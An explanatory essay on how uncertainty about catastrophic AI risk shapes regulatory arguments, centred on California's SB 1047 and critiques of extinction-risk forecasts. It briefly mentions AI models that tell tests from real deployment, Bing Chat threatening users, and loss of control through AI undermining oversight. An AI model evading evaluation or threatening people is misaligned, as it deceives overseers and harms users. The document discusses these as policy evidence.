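# Uncertainty as a rhetorical weapon in fights over AI regulation since 2023

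## How not knowing became an argument about AI rules

Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere have argued over rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which are usually very expensive to train. Much of the argument concerns catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that an AI system causes or enables mass deaths, very large economic damage or a lasting loss of human control. Many people have estimated that chance, but nobody has a reliable number or a method that a sceptic would have to accept.

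Both sides use this uncertainty. Opponents of regulation can say that nobody knows how likely an AI disaster is, so the state shouldn't restrict anyone because of it. Supporters can cite the same uncertainty to argue that companies shouldn't race ahead without safeguards. The premise can't support both conclusions by itself, so each side has added something to it, usually an unstated view about who should have to prove what.

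The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. A government that acts early may entrench a rule that does not work, but one that waits for conclusive data may be too late to prevent harm.

### Why nobody has the number

The usual way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. A car insurer, for example, looks at the accidents of similar drivers in the same city. Forecasters call such a set of cases a reference class, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that human extinction caused by AI has none. People have tried substitutes, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but these have little to do with whether anyone will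 build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

When engineers have too few accidents to calculate a failure rate, they can estimate the risk from the system's parts. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined them into a figure for the whole. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) draw on a workshop of 22 experts to explain why this method transfers badly to AI. The analyst needs to know in advance roughly how the system can fail, and nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose model could fail in open-ended settings. The models also keep improving, which can shift the probabilities suddenly. Specialists disagree about both the structure of the scenarios and the figures to put into them.

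The estimated risk of an attack can depend heavily on whether its steps are independent. Suppose an attack needs five steps and each succeeds half the time. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time (0.5 to the fifth power). If one underlying skill decides all five, it succeeds 50% of the time. Most current risk models assume independence, and Jackson and colleagues think the assumption is rarely justified. It also gets harder to check as models add parameters, because five parameters make ten pairs that might be correlated and ten parameters make forty-five.

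In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) think that analysts cannot list all the possible events with frontier AI. This would be a deeper uncertainty than the kind the economist Frank Knight described in 1921, in which people can list the possible events but cannot give odds for them. They contrast AI with new medicines. Doctors may not know how often a drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is, and trials usually produce enough cases to count.

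AI companies have some of the missing evidence. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how a model did on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues note that much of this stays undisclosed, partly for respectable reasons such as security and trade secrets. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft web assistant that threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft patched it but never published a report on what had gone wrong. So when a developer says that there is no public evidence of a problem, this may be partly because the developer has not disclosed what it knows.

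There is no measured probability of an AI catastrophe, so people rely on surveys. In a late 2022 forecasting tournament discussed by Narayanan and Kapoor, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median for specialist forecasters was 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a poll of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of these risks, their average estimate was at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took new measures. The highest-ranked risk, AI with dangerous capabilities, averaged 21.5%.

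The survey is a weaker answer to the sceptics than it seems. "Catastrophic" could mean over a million deaths, but it could also mean over $100 billion in losses, which a bad enough cyberattack might cause without killing anyone. A politician who quotes the 21.5% should explain what "catastrophic" covers. Saeri and colleagues write that their figures record expert belief, not calibrated real-world frequencies. The published interval, 16.9% to 26.4%, applies to the panel's average and doesn't show how far that average is from the truth.

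This condition is usually called deep uncertainty. It occurs when experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would yield them. It also arises outside AI. For example, an engineer may have to choose the height of a sea wall for the year 2100 when models of melting ice sheets give different predictions and modelers disagree about which to trust. The engineer still has to make a choice, and building no wall is one of the options.

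### Three kinds of uncertainty

"The risk is uncertain" can mean that nobody knows whether the harm can happen at all, how likely it is, or whether a given rule would reduce it. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) separates uncertainty about what the effects will be from uncertainty about their likelihood, which roughly covers the first two meanings. Discussions tend to leave out the third, although it matters most to a legislator voting on a bill.

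Loss of control is the main AI risk where people dispute whether it is possible at all. Bengio and colleagues explain that AI systems could permanently escape human control only if they had the capability to undermine oversight, a propensity to use it, and a setting that gave them the opportunity. Some experts think that AI systems will never acquire the capability, or that monitoring will catch the behaviour in time. Others think outcomes as bad as extinction are plausible. This dispute is about how minds and machines work, and a survey average does little to settle it.

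With biological weapons, by contrast, nobody doubts that a pathogen can kill a great many people. The dispute is over how much an AI model adds to what an attacker could already do, which policy people call marginal risk. Carpenter and colleagues describe an exercise at the research organisation RAND in which teams played terrorists planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little appreciable difference to their plans. This is evidence about likelihood for the models of that time, but it does not carry over to later ones. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices.

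A legislator couldn't tell from either finding whether a particular bill is any good. Someone could be certain of the danger and still think a rule useless, for example because dangerous work would move abroad, or think the danger remote and still support a rule that is easy to follow, such as a duty to report accidents. Judging a rule takes separate evidence about the rule itself. Bengio and colleagues report, for instance, that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which is a problem for any law that relies on testing before release, whatever the size of the danger.

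A single probability of disaster already reflects people's future efforts to prevent it, so a government cannot use it to judge what those efforts are worth. A reader illustrated this in a comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay with the example of a large asteroid on course for Earth. People would try to divert it, and a forecast that assumed they would succeed would put the risk low. It would be silly to conclude from that forecast that nobody need bother.

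Speakers on both sides treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. An opponent shows that nobody can estimate the likelihood of harm and concludes that the bill would do nothing. A supporter shows that the harm is possible and enormous and concludes that the bill, with its specific thresholds, deserves a vote. The supporter's argument may justify doing something, but it doesn't justify those thresholds.

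### Burden of proof and regulatory capture

A burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. American law places it on the company for new drugs and generally on the regulator for dietary supplements. A company must show that a new drug is safe and that it works before selling it, so the drug stays off the market if the evidence is poor. A supplement with equally poor evidence can generally stay on sale, because the regulator must show that it is dangerous before removing it.

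Most of the AI dispute is over who should bear the burden of proof on frontier models. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on whoever wants to restrict AI development, because they think a liberal state should not limit freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A safety advocate would place it on whoever wants to build something that might kill people who never agreed to the risk. Seventeen researchers take a middle position in an article that Casper and colleagues quote. They ask for a high standard of evidence if the policy is "highly committal", which leaves room for a lower standard for lighter rules. Choosing among these positions means choosing which mistake one would rather make. More data on AI helps with that choice only so far as it shows how bad each mistake would be.

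Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the firms being regulated. The standard example is American aviation. From 1938 to 1978, a federal board decided who could fly which routes, and it did not let in one new major long-distance airline, which protected the existing ones from competition. The worry in AI is that when nobody can measure a danger, the largest developers have unusual room to define the remedy and can propose one that only they can afford.

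Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, point out that a match between a rule and what some group wanted does not by itself establish regulatory capture. They examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, partly to see whether industry was swamping regulators with technical material. They found that it was not, and that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters did in comments of equal length. This rules out only one channel of influence, since companies can also lobby in private or fund the research that others cite.

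### Honest, selective and manufactured doubt

People who stress uncertainty may be expressing one of three kinds of doubt. In honest doubt, the speaker finds the evidence weak and would say so whichever way it pointed. In selective doubt, the speaker questions only the other side's claims. In manufactured doubt, the speaker deliberately exaggerates scientific uncertainty to delay regulation, as the tobacco industry did. Speakers in all three cases can use the same words in a committee hearing, so the words alone don't show which kind of doubt it is.

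An honest doubter can usually say beforehand what would change their mind. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has applied this standard to people who look for danger. In a line that Lawfare quotes, he says they must search in a way that "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger". Sceptics should likewise be able to name a finding that would alarm them. Supporting the collection of missing evidence also counts in a doubter's favour. Someone who complains about a lack of evidence and then fights every reporting requirement invites suspicion, though their objection to the paperwork may be sincere.

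Readers can detect selective doubt by comparing what a speaker demands of others with what the same speaker asserts. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argues that nobody can estimate the risk of extinction, then adds that restricting AI development is likely to increase it. Another reader asked whether the uncertainty didn't also apply to that claim. The complaint is fair but doesn't prove that they doubted selectively. They promised the supporting argument for a later essay, and one can sometimes know the direction of an effect without knowing the size of the thing affected. They also state openly that they scrutinise high estimates harder because the people calling for restrictions carry the burden of proof, so opponents can dispute that standard. On the other side, an advocate who treats the 21.5% from the expert survey as a measurement but dismisses a company's estimate of compliance costs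 as guesswork is also doubting selectively.

Showing that doubt was manufactured requires evidence of what the speaker privately believed, such as internal memos, payments for a wanted result, or testimony from insiders. Casper and colleagues cite S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who helped run the company's campaign of denial, later broke with it, and wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "usually the first reaction of the guilty". Innocent people also ask for proof, so the remark is more useful as a confession than as a test for manufactured doubt. For AI, Casper and colleagues point to wording similar to that used in the tobacco and climate disputes, and to company money in academic research. These are reasons to look for internal memos, but they are much weaker evidence than the memos themselves would be.

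A speaker's interest does not settle the matter either. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen authors who asked for a high standard of evidence had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose, but should have. They list no such ties for the other twelve, who signed the same text, and the ties do not show whether the five believed it. If interest were enough to disqualify a speaker, hardly anyone could take part in the debate. Investors lose money if rules restrict their companies, the developers who warn of catastrophe also sell the product, and safety researchers depend on funders who take the danger seriously.

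### The positions and how they arose

Opponents of regulation argue that the danger is speculative, inferred from argument or extrapolation rather than observed harm, and that this is too little to justify restrictions. Casper and colleagues, like many safety advocates, reply that demanding proof often serves to delay regulation. Critics of the AI companies argue that the warnings are hype and that the companies issuing them stand to gain from the resulting rules. People on both the right and the left share this worry. On the left, Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Advocates of precaution argue that when the possible harm is vast and irreversible, not knowing its likelihood is itself a reason to act.

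- 2023: AI researchers and executives warn of catastrophe in open letters, and governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England commission the series of reports that Bengio chairs.
- 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, and asks for rules based on empirical evidence.
- 2025: California enacts a lighter law, SB 53, under which frontier developers must assess risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.
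- June and July 2026: Amodei calls for government power to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), and a United Nations panel warns, in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, that clear evidence may come too late to act on.
- September 2026: David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls the alarm over AI "a panic" in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

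## California's SB 1047 and the charge of hypothetical risk

SB 1047 was the first major American fight over a law aimed at catastrophic risk from AI. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. The members of Congress who campaigned hardest against it were also Democrats, so party loyalty explains little. Opponents called the danger hypothetical, but many also had objections that would have stood even if everyone had agreed on its size, so it takes work to tell how much the uncertainty mattered.

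### What the bill required

The bill covered very few models. The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) included a model only if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained the model further, took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of over $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the operation counts every year, while the dollar figures would have changed only with inflation.

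Before training such a model, the developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for dangerous abilities and when it would shut the model down. The public would get a redacted copy, and the state attorney general could ask for the full one. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could reasonably cause a "critical harm" and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. From 2026, an independent auditor would check all this every year. The developer had 72 hours to report any incident that raised the risk of critical harm, such as the theft of a model.

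SB 1047 defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a human would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. It extended to other harms "of comparable severity". The bill did not specify how many deaths would count as "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which was a version of the marginal-risk test that sceptics often ask for.

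Most of the bill's requirements concerned developers' processes, such as testing, documentation and incident reporting. One clause went further and forbade a developer to release a covered model, or to use it for much beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

Under the bill, the attorney general could sue violators. If a violation caused death, injury, damage to property or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model that barely met the $100 million threshold, those maximum fines would be about $10 million and $30 million. The bill also protected whistleblowers, required large computing centres to check the identity of customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, and included plans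 for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

Legislators amended the bill ten times, according to the official history reproduced in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. The change most relevant to uncertainty was to the standard a developer had to meet. As introduced, the bill excused a developer from most duties if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability. A later version required "reasonable assurance" of safety. The final text required reasonable care to avoid producing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

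A developer who must give assurance has to become confident that the model is safe, which is harder the less anyone understands the model. Under a duty of care, the developer has to behave as a careful company would. Ignorance then hurts the company less, because a court judges its actions by what it could have known. Under the final text, courts would have had to consider the quality of the company's safety protocol, whether the company followed it, how it compared with rivals' protocols, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) notes that reasonable care has hundreds of years of precedent, and predicts that the change from assurance to care would have made safety work less rigorous and the law more certain. The comparison with rivals also had a weakness, since a company with a poor protocol could look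 careful if its competitors' protocols were worse.

The other main amendments mostly narrowed the bill as well:

| Matter | Earlier versions | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| False statements to the state | Penalty of perjury | Civil liability |
| Enforcement before any harm | Attorney general could sue over negligent safety practices | Large fines only after harm or at an imminent threat |
| Shutdown duty | Wording that could include models already released to the public | Only models the developer controls |
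| Covered models | Computing power alone | Computing power and cost |
| Oversight | A Frontier Model Division | A nine-member Board of Frontier Models |

Anthropic cited the immaturity of safety science to argue for a different law, rather than for no law as others did. In July 2024 the company offered its support if legislators changed the text. It argued that safety practices were too immature for the state to enforce in advance, and that the law should deter developers by holding them responsible for results. Anthropic asked for the amendment limiting enforcement before harm occurs, which Brookings says was the most significant amendment and greatly weakened the bill. After the amendments, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the benefits now probably outweighed the costs, but that Anthropic was not certain of this.

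Brookings says the amendment barred lawsuits until a critical harm had happened or was imminent, which slightly overstates the limit in the enrolled text. The text tied the large fines to much smaller harms, such as a single injury, and listed court orders among the remedies without requiring any harm.

### The charge that the danger was hypothetical

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, made the fullest version of the charge in an August 7 letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable risks such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. She also wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models.

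Her source for that sentence was a 2024 paper on open models led by Sayash Kapoor, one of the two critics of extinction estimates in the previous section. It concluded that existing research was too thin to show how much risk open models add beyond that of older technologies. That supports her claim of "little evidence" of danger, but Lofgren left out that the research also provides little evidence of safety.

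Lofgren also wrote that the bill's requirements were premature because the standard evaluations that would show a developer whether a model could cause a critical harm did not exist yet. Her doubt here was about whether the rule would work. This is her better argument, because even someone who fully expected a disaster could accept that a compulsory test that measures nothing only produces paperwork. The bill's defenders could answer that developers would choose their own tests and be judged on how carefully they chose them, but that answer assumes developers have an informative test to choose.

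Eight California Democrats in the House, including Lofgren, wrote to Newsom on August 15. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reports their objection that no developer could fairly be asked to "completely control" how customers use a product. Four days later, after the Assembly amended the bill, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly that there was still "a lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law and that it put "speculative misuse" ahead of scams and non-consensual pornography. They also praised the bill's public reporting requirements, which they thought would help reveal the true risks of frontier systems. It counts in their favour that they supported a way to collect the evidence they said was missing.

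Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had led AI projects at Google and Baidu, told the Financial Times in June 2024 that the bill created large liabilities for "science-fiction risks". Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* likewise compared the bill to *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*. Neither criticism addresses the bill's definition of critical harm, which begins with weapons that already exist and with cyberattacks. Whether AI would make such attacks much easier was then an open question, but a separate one from whether machines might turn on people.

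Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, raised a different worry in a Fortune op-ed in August. In a passage that Brookings quotes, she feared that "budding coders and entrepreneurs" would have to "predict every possible use of their model". She was right that nobody can do this. Her argument is about how people will use a general-purpose tool, so it would apply even to a model with no exotic abilities. Meta complained in a letter, as Lofgren had, that the bill relied on standards that did not exist, but it put more weight on the threat to open-source AI.

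### Objections that did not need uncertainty

The open-source objection was probably the most serious of these. When a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, anyone can download and alter them, and the developer can't take them back. Lofgren feared that developers would stop releasing weights if they could be liable for what strangers did with them. Brookings grants that a jury might well find such a release careless if the model had dangerous abilities, since people can strip the safeguards from open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The burden on open-source AI would therefore have been heaviest where the models were most dangerous, which a supporter of the bill would say was its purpose.

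OpenAI's letter to Wiener in August argued mainly for federal rules, on the grounds that national security is a federal matter and a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Lofgren and Eshoo agreed. They added that someone in another state could publish a model that helps people make biological weapons, and Californians could then download it, so they thought it better for Congress to control the physical equipment needed to make such weapons. This argument is about where to intervene, and if anything it gets stronger as the danger becomes more certain, because choosing the most effective measure then matters more.

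Others objected that the bill regulated the technology instead of its uses. The coalition letter that NetChoice (2024) published said the bill's "fundamental problem" was that it "regulates model development instead of misuse". Ng compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and thought the law should deal with the bomb. The comparison works well for misuse by an identifiable person, but badly if the damage is too large for a later lawsuit to repair or if only the developer could have prevented it.

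The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead in AI. Lofgren warned that companies might leave California, and called this "not entirely speculative" because Meta had just withheld some of its models from Europe. Wiener answered that earlier predictions of an exodus, such as those over the state's privacy law, had been wrong. Both were extrapolating from a case or two. Lofgren held this forecast to a looser standard than forecasts of harm from AI, though Meta had at least already done something similar.

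Lofgren and Eshoo also worried that a law covering only a few major firms would give those firms influence over the regulator, a problem known as regulatory capture. This argument is awkward for anyone who also wanted small companies exempted, because the exemption would make large firms the regulator's main contacts, but removing it would burden startups.

### How supporters answered

In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) denied that the bill was about existential risk. He said it addressed "severe and very tangible risks", by which he meant new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down power grids or banks. He cited developers who had named such weapons as a potential threat from their models, and an expert who had tested one model and found that it had become "quite good" in a year. He thus offered evidence of a trend and expert judgement, but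 no evidence that anybody had come close to making a weapon with AI's help. In the RAND exercise mentioned earlier, a language model had made little appreciable difference.

Wiener answered the complaint that the bill ignored present harms by saying that California considers bills one at a time. He listed nine others on topics such as deepfakes, election content and discrimination, and said that about 30 AI bills were still moving through the legislature. He was right, because a law against one danger does not have to deal with the rest. Lofgren's objection would have had more force if SB 1047 had been crowding out the other bills.

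He wrote that anyone who waits for standards to become completely clear will "never enact any legislation at all". That claim is too strong, since standards do mature and Lofgren had asked for further study, not perfection. But she hadn't said how much study would be enough.

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote to the state's leaders on the same day as Lofgren. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they conceded that "the exact nature and timing of these risks remain uncertain", but were confident that the risks were probable and large enough to make safety testing necessary. They did not estimate the probability, but even a modest chance of mass deaths could justify a few tests that cost little next to a $100 million training run.

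They also answered the "science fiction" charge by arguing that if the risks are imaginary, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This is true of liability, because a company can't owe damages for a disaster that never happens. But companies would have to pay for the protocols, audits and lawyers whether or not the risks were real, and the clause against release might lead them to hold back a harmless model out of caution.

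In September more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, urged Newsom to sign the bill. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons. Many of them worked for firms that had opposed the bill or declined to endorse it, so their employers' interest can't explain their view. They were also well placed to see evidence that the public could not, but their letter didn't disclose any, so a sceptical reader could take it only as informed opinion.

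### Misstatements and polls

Some of the arguments from uncertainty depended on misreading the bill. Critics said that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no use of their model could cause a catastrophe, which a group of researchers at the California Institute of Technology called virtually impossible. As Brookings notes, the version they were criticising required reasonable assurance and stated that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The misreading mattered because a law that demands proof of safety nobody can supply amounts to a ban, and every gap in the science becomes an argument against it. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) still complained of "unrealistic guarantees" on September 6, after legislators had changed the standard to reasonable care. It also claimed that the bill imposed liability "regardless of culpability", which is hard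 to reconcile with a duty of care, although the clause against release included no condition about what the developer knew.

Brookings documents two other clear errors:

- Y Combinator, a firm that funds startups, promoted the claim that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Perjury in California requires a person to state something they know to be false, so an honest mistake about a model would not have qualified.
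- Li, the Chamber of Progress and Andreessen Horowitz all described the bill as if it applied to small developers. It imposed its duties on developers only above the cost thresholds. Small companies could still have suffered indirectly, if large ones had stopped giving models away, and that was a fair thing to worry about.

The dispute over the "kill switch" is less clear-cut. Li said that the shutdown duty would destroy open-source AI, because developers cannot switch off copies that other people hold. Lofgren feared the opposite, that developers could switch a model off whenever they liked, so nobody would risk building a business on it. Wiener replied to her on August 11 that the bill was "clear" that the duty ended once the model left the developer's possession. This overstated how clear the bill was. Brookings found that the text at that time still applied the duty to "a covered model"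 without a qualification, and legislators added one only in the final amendments.

Lofgren also wrote that firms would have to "adhere" to voluntary guidance that did not exist. The Nation (2024) called this "simply not true". It said that the federal standards agency had begun to publish such guidance and that the bill required developers only to "consider" it, which is the wording in the final text.

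Supporters and opponents of the bill both had polls in their favour. Wiener's office said in a press release that polls had repeatedly found "overwhelming, bipartisan support". Three surveys of Californians by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found support ranging from 59% in July to 70% in late August. A poll commissioned by the California Chamber of Commerce found 28% in favour and 46% against.

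The wording of the questions explains much of the gap. The institute described a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable if they failed to take appropriate precautions and their models caused catastrophic harm. The Chamber described a new state agency, orders from bureaucrats, and fines of tens of millions of dollars for small startups. It mentioned companies leaving the state but no danger from AI. The Chamber's wording was less accurate, because a small startup could hardly have met the $100 million threshold, but the institute's question left out the costs. Few respondents had probably heard of the bill beforehand, so the polls mostly measured reactions to the descriptions they used, and neither result is strong evidence of what Californians would have thought after hearing both cases.

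### The votes and the veto

According to the official history, the bill passed the Senate by 32 to 1 in May and the Assembly by 48 to 16 on August 28. The Senate approved the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9 the next day. The official Assembly count is higher than the 41 to 9 that Ghaffary (2024) reported on the evening of the vote, probably because members can add their votes after the first count. Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine, even though the amendments had mostly weakened the bill.

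In his veto message, Newsom (2024) disagreed with sceptics who saw no problem to solve, writing that "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He accepted that California might need its own law if Congress did nothing, but said such a law "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He praised federal work "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", a phrase that appears word for word in Lofgren's letter of August 7. The match doesn't prove that his office borrowed the phrase, but he clearly knew the distinction between demonstrable and hypothetical risks. At a technology conference twelve days before the veto, he had asked which AI risks were which and had worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers.

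Governor Newsom objected mainly to the bill's scope. He feared that its focus on the largest and most expensive models would give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one.

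Newsom's demand for evidence and his complaint about smaller models can be read as consistent if both are objections to the bill's threshold. Training cost is a crude proxy for danger, and someone who wants rules based on evidence could reasonably ask the state to measure the danger directly. The bill's text gives him some support, since the state agency could have lowered the operation count each year but not the $100 million floor. A dangerous model that was cheap to train would have stayed outside the law however much evidence the agency collected.

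The fit is poor in other respects. Newsom cited no evidence that small models were becoming dangerous. He wrote that they "may emerge" as such, the kind of forecast the bill's opponents had spent the summer calling speculative. Taken seriously, it also supports a broader law, which would have covered the startups and academics the critics wanted to protect. Legislators had added the cost test largely to protect smaller companies. Some of the research he praised was already part of the bill, which required developers to consider guidance from the same federal institute.

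Newsom also did not say what evidence would have led him to sign the bill. He asked for an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, which is not a standard method. He did arrange for some of the missing work by asking Li and other academics to help develop guardrails for the technology. Lofgren welcomed the veto in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), and repeated that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data".

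Uncertainty seems to have mattered less in the veto than the phrase "empirical evidence" suggests. The governor's complaint about the threshold would have been a reason to refuse the bill even without the sentences about evidence. Without that complaint, his message would have been a thin basis for a veto, because he thinks the danger is real, wants to act before a catastrophe, and asks for a better-informed rule without saying what it should be. But the complaint can't have been decisive by itself, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, also selects models by the computing power used to train them. The message doesn't show what moved him in private, where companies, investors and members of Congress had been pressing him, and it opens by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

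## The case that the risk is too speculative to regulate

In the fight over SB 1047, most people who called the danger hypothetical did so in a few sentences of a longer letter. Academics and one investor argued it more fully in essays between July and December 2024. They mostly leave open how likely a catastrophe is. They argue that nobody has shown, by a method others can check, that it is likely enough to justify restricting what people may build. Describing a frightening scenario doesn't rebut this argument, because they already grant that such scenarios are conceivable.

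### Why a probability needs a method

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there, argue that a state that restricts people because of a forecast owes them a reason, even though someone giving odds on a horse race does not. They consider three sources for a reason that might convince a sceptic: past frequencies, a theory of how the system works, and the judgement of someone with a good track record. They rule out past frequencies because extinction from AI has no reference class of similar past events.

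With a good theory, scientists can estimate the risk of an event that no one has recorded. No one has recorded an asteroid strike that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to estimate how often a large one should occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how much dust would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the brain, and then guessing how much computing the brain does. Even if both guesses were right, they would be no help in predicting whether people would lose control of the machine.

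The remaining basis for estimating the risk is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the reasons participants wrote down in the 2022 forecasting tournament were mostly speculation anyone might offer. In one scenario, an AI cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally wipes out humanity.

A track record could still justify trust in a forecaster who can't explain a number, but Narayanan and Kapoor think no record could show skill at judging very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. F reports it exactly, while G never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, G is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and by less than one percentage point.

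G's floor, ε, is 0.01 here. F's average lead is around ε² under the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, and around ε³ under the Brier score, which uses squared errors. Luck makes individual scores vary far more than this, so detecting F's lead would take on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts (a hundred million) with the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare risks.

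This conclusion is too strong. The numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events. If both answered the same questions, much of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either score. If all the questions concerned events with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. Someone who gives 1% to each of a thousand unrelated events should see about ten of them happen, and if none does, the forecasts were too high. But there aren't a thousand events that resemble extinction from AI, and skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over, so the more important part of the objection still holds.

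Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also encourages unsure forecasters to guess high, because it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens.

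The errors matter because some safety advocates multiply the probability of a disaster by its size. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people comes to 80 million expected deaths, which might justify stopping AI development. A 0.01% chance comes to 800,000, which makes a much weaker case for stopping. If no method can distinguish the two probabilities, the policy depends on a number that nobody can defend. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They don't object to forecasts of test results or economic effects, where forecasters can build a relevant track record.

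### What a missing number proves

One reply is that a risk can be large even when there is no past frequency to estimate it from. Casper and colleagues cite an example from the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, in which early research on the ozone layer predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that those scientists had a physical theory. The theory explains why the ozone forecast deserved more trust than a guess about AI, but it gives no reason to think the AI risk is low.

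Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to know that the risk is low. They mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, and they reply that this is about a thousand times too high to count as optimism. That would put an optimist's figure near 0.015%. But if forecasters can't distinguish 1% from 0.01%, nobody can show that the risk is that low. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore counts against anyone who is confident about the size of the risk, including those who think it is small.

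A reader who commented on the essay agreed that policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether they shouldn't also help if the risk is high. A small fund for safety research would easily be worthwhile if the risk is negligible, and might be far too little if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer with their rule about the burden of proof, but someone who rejects that rule can accept everything they say about forecasting and still support restrictions.

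### AI as a normal technology

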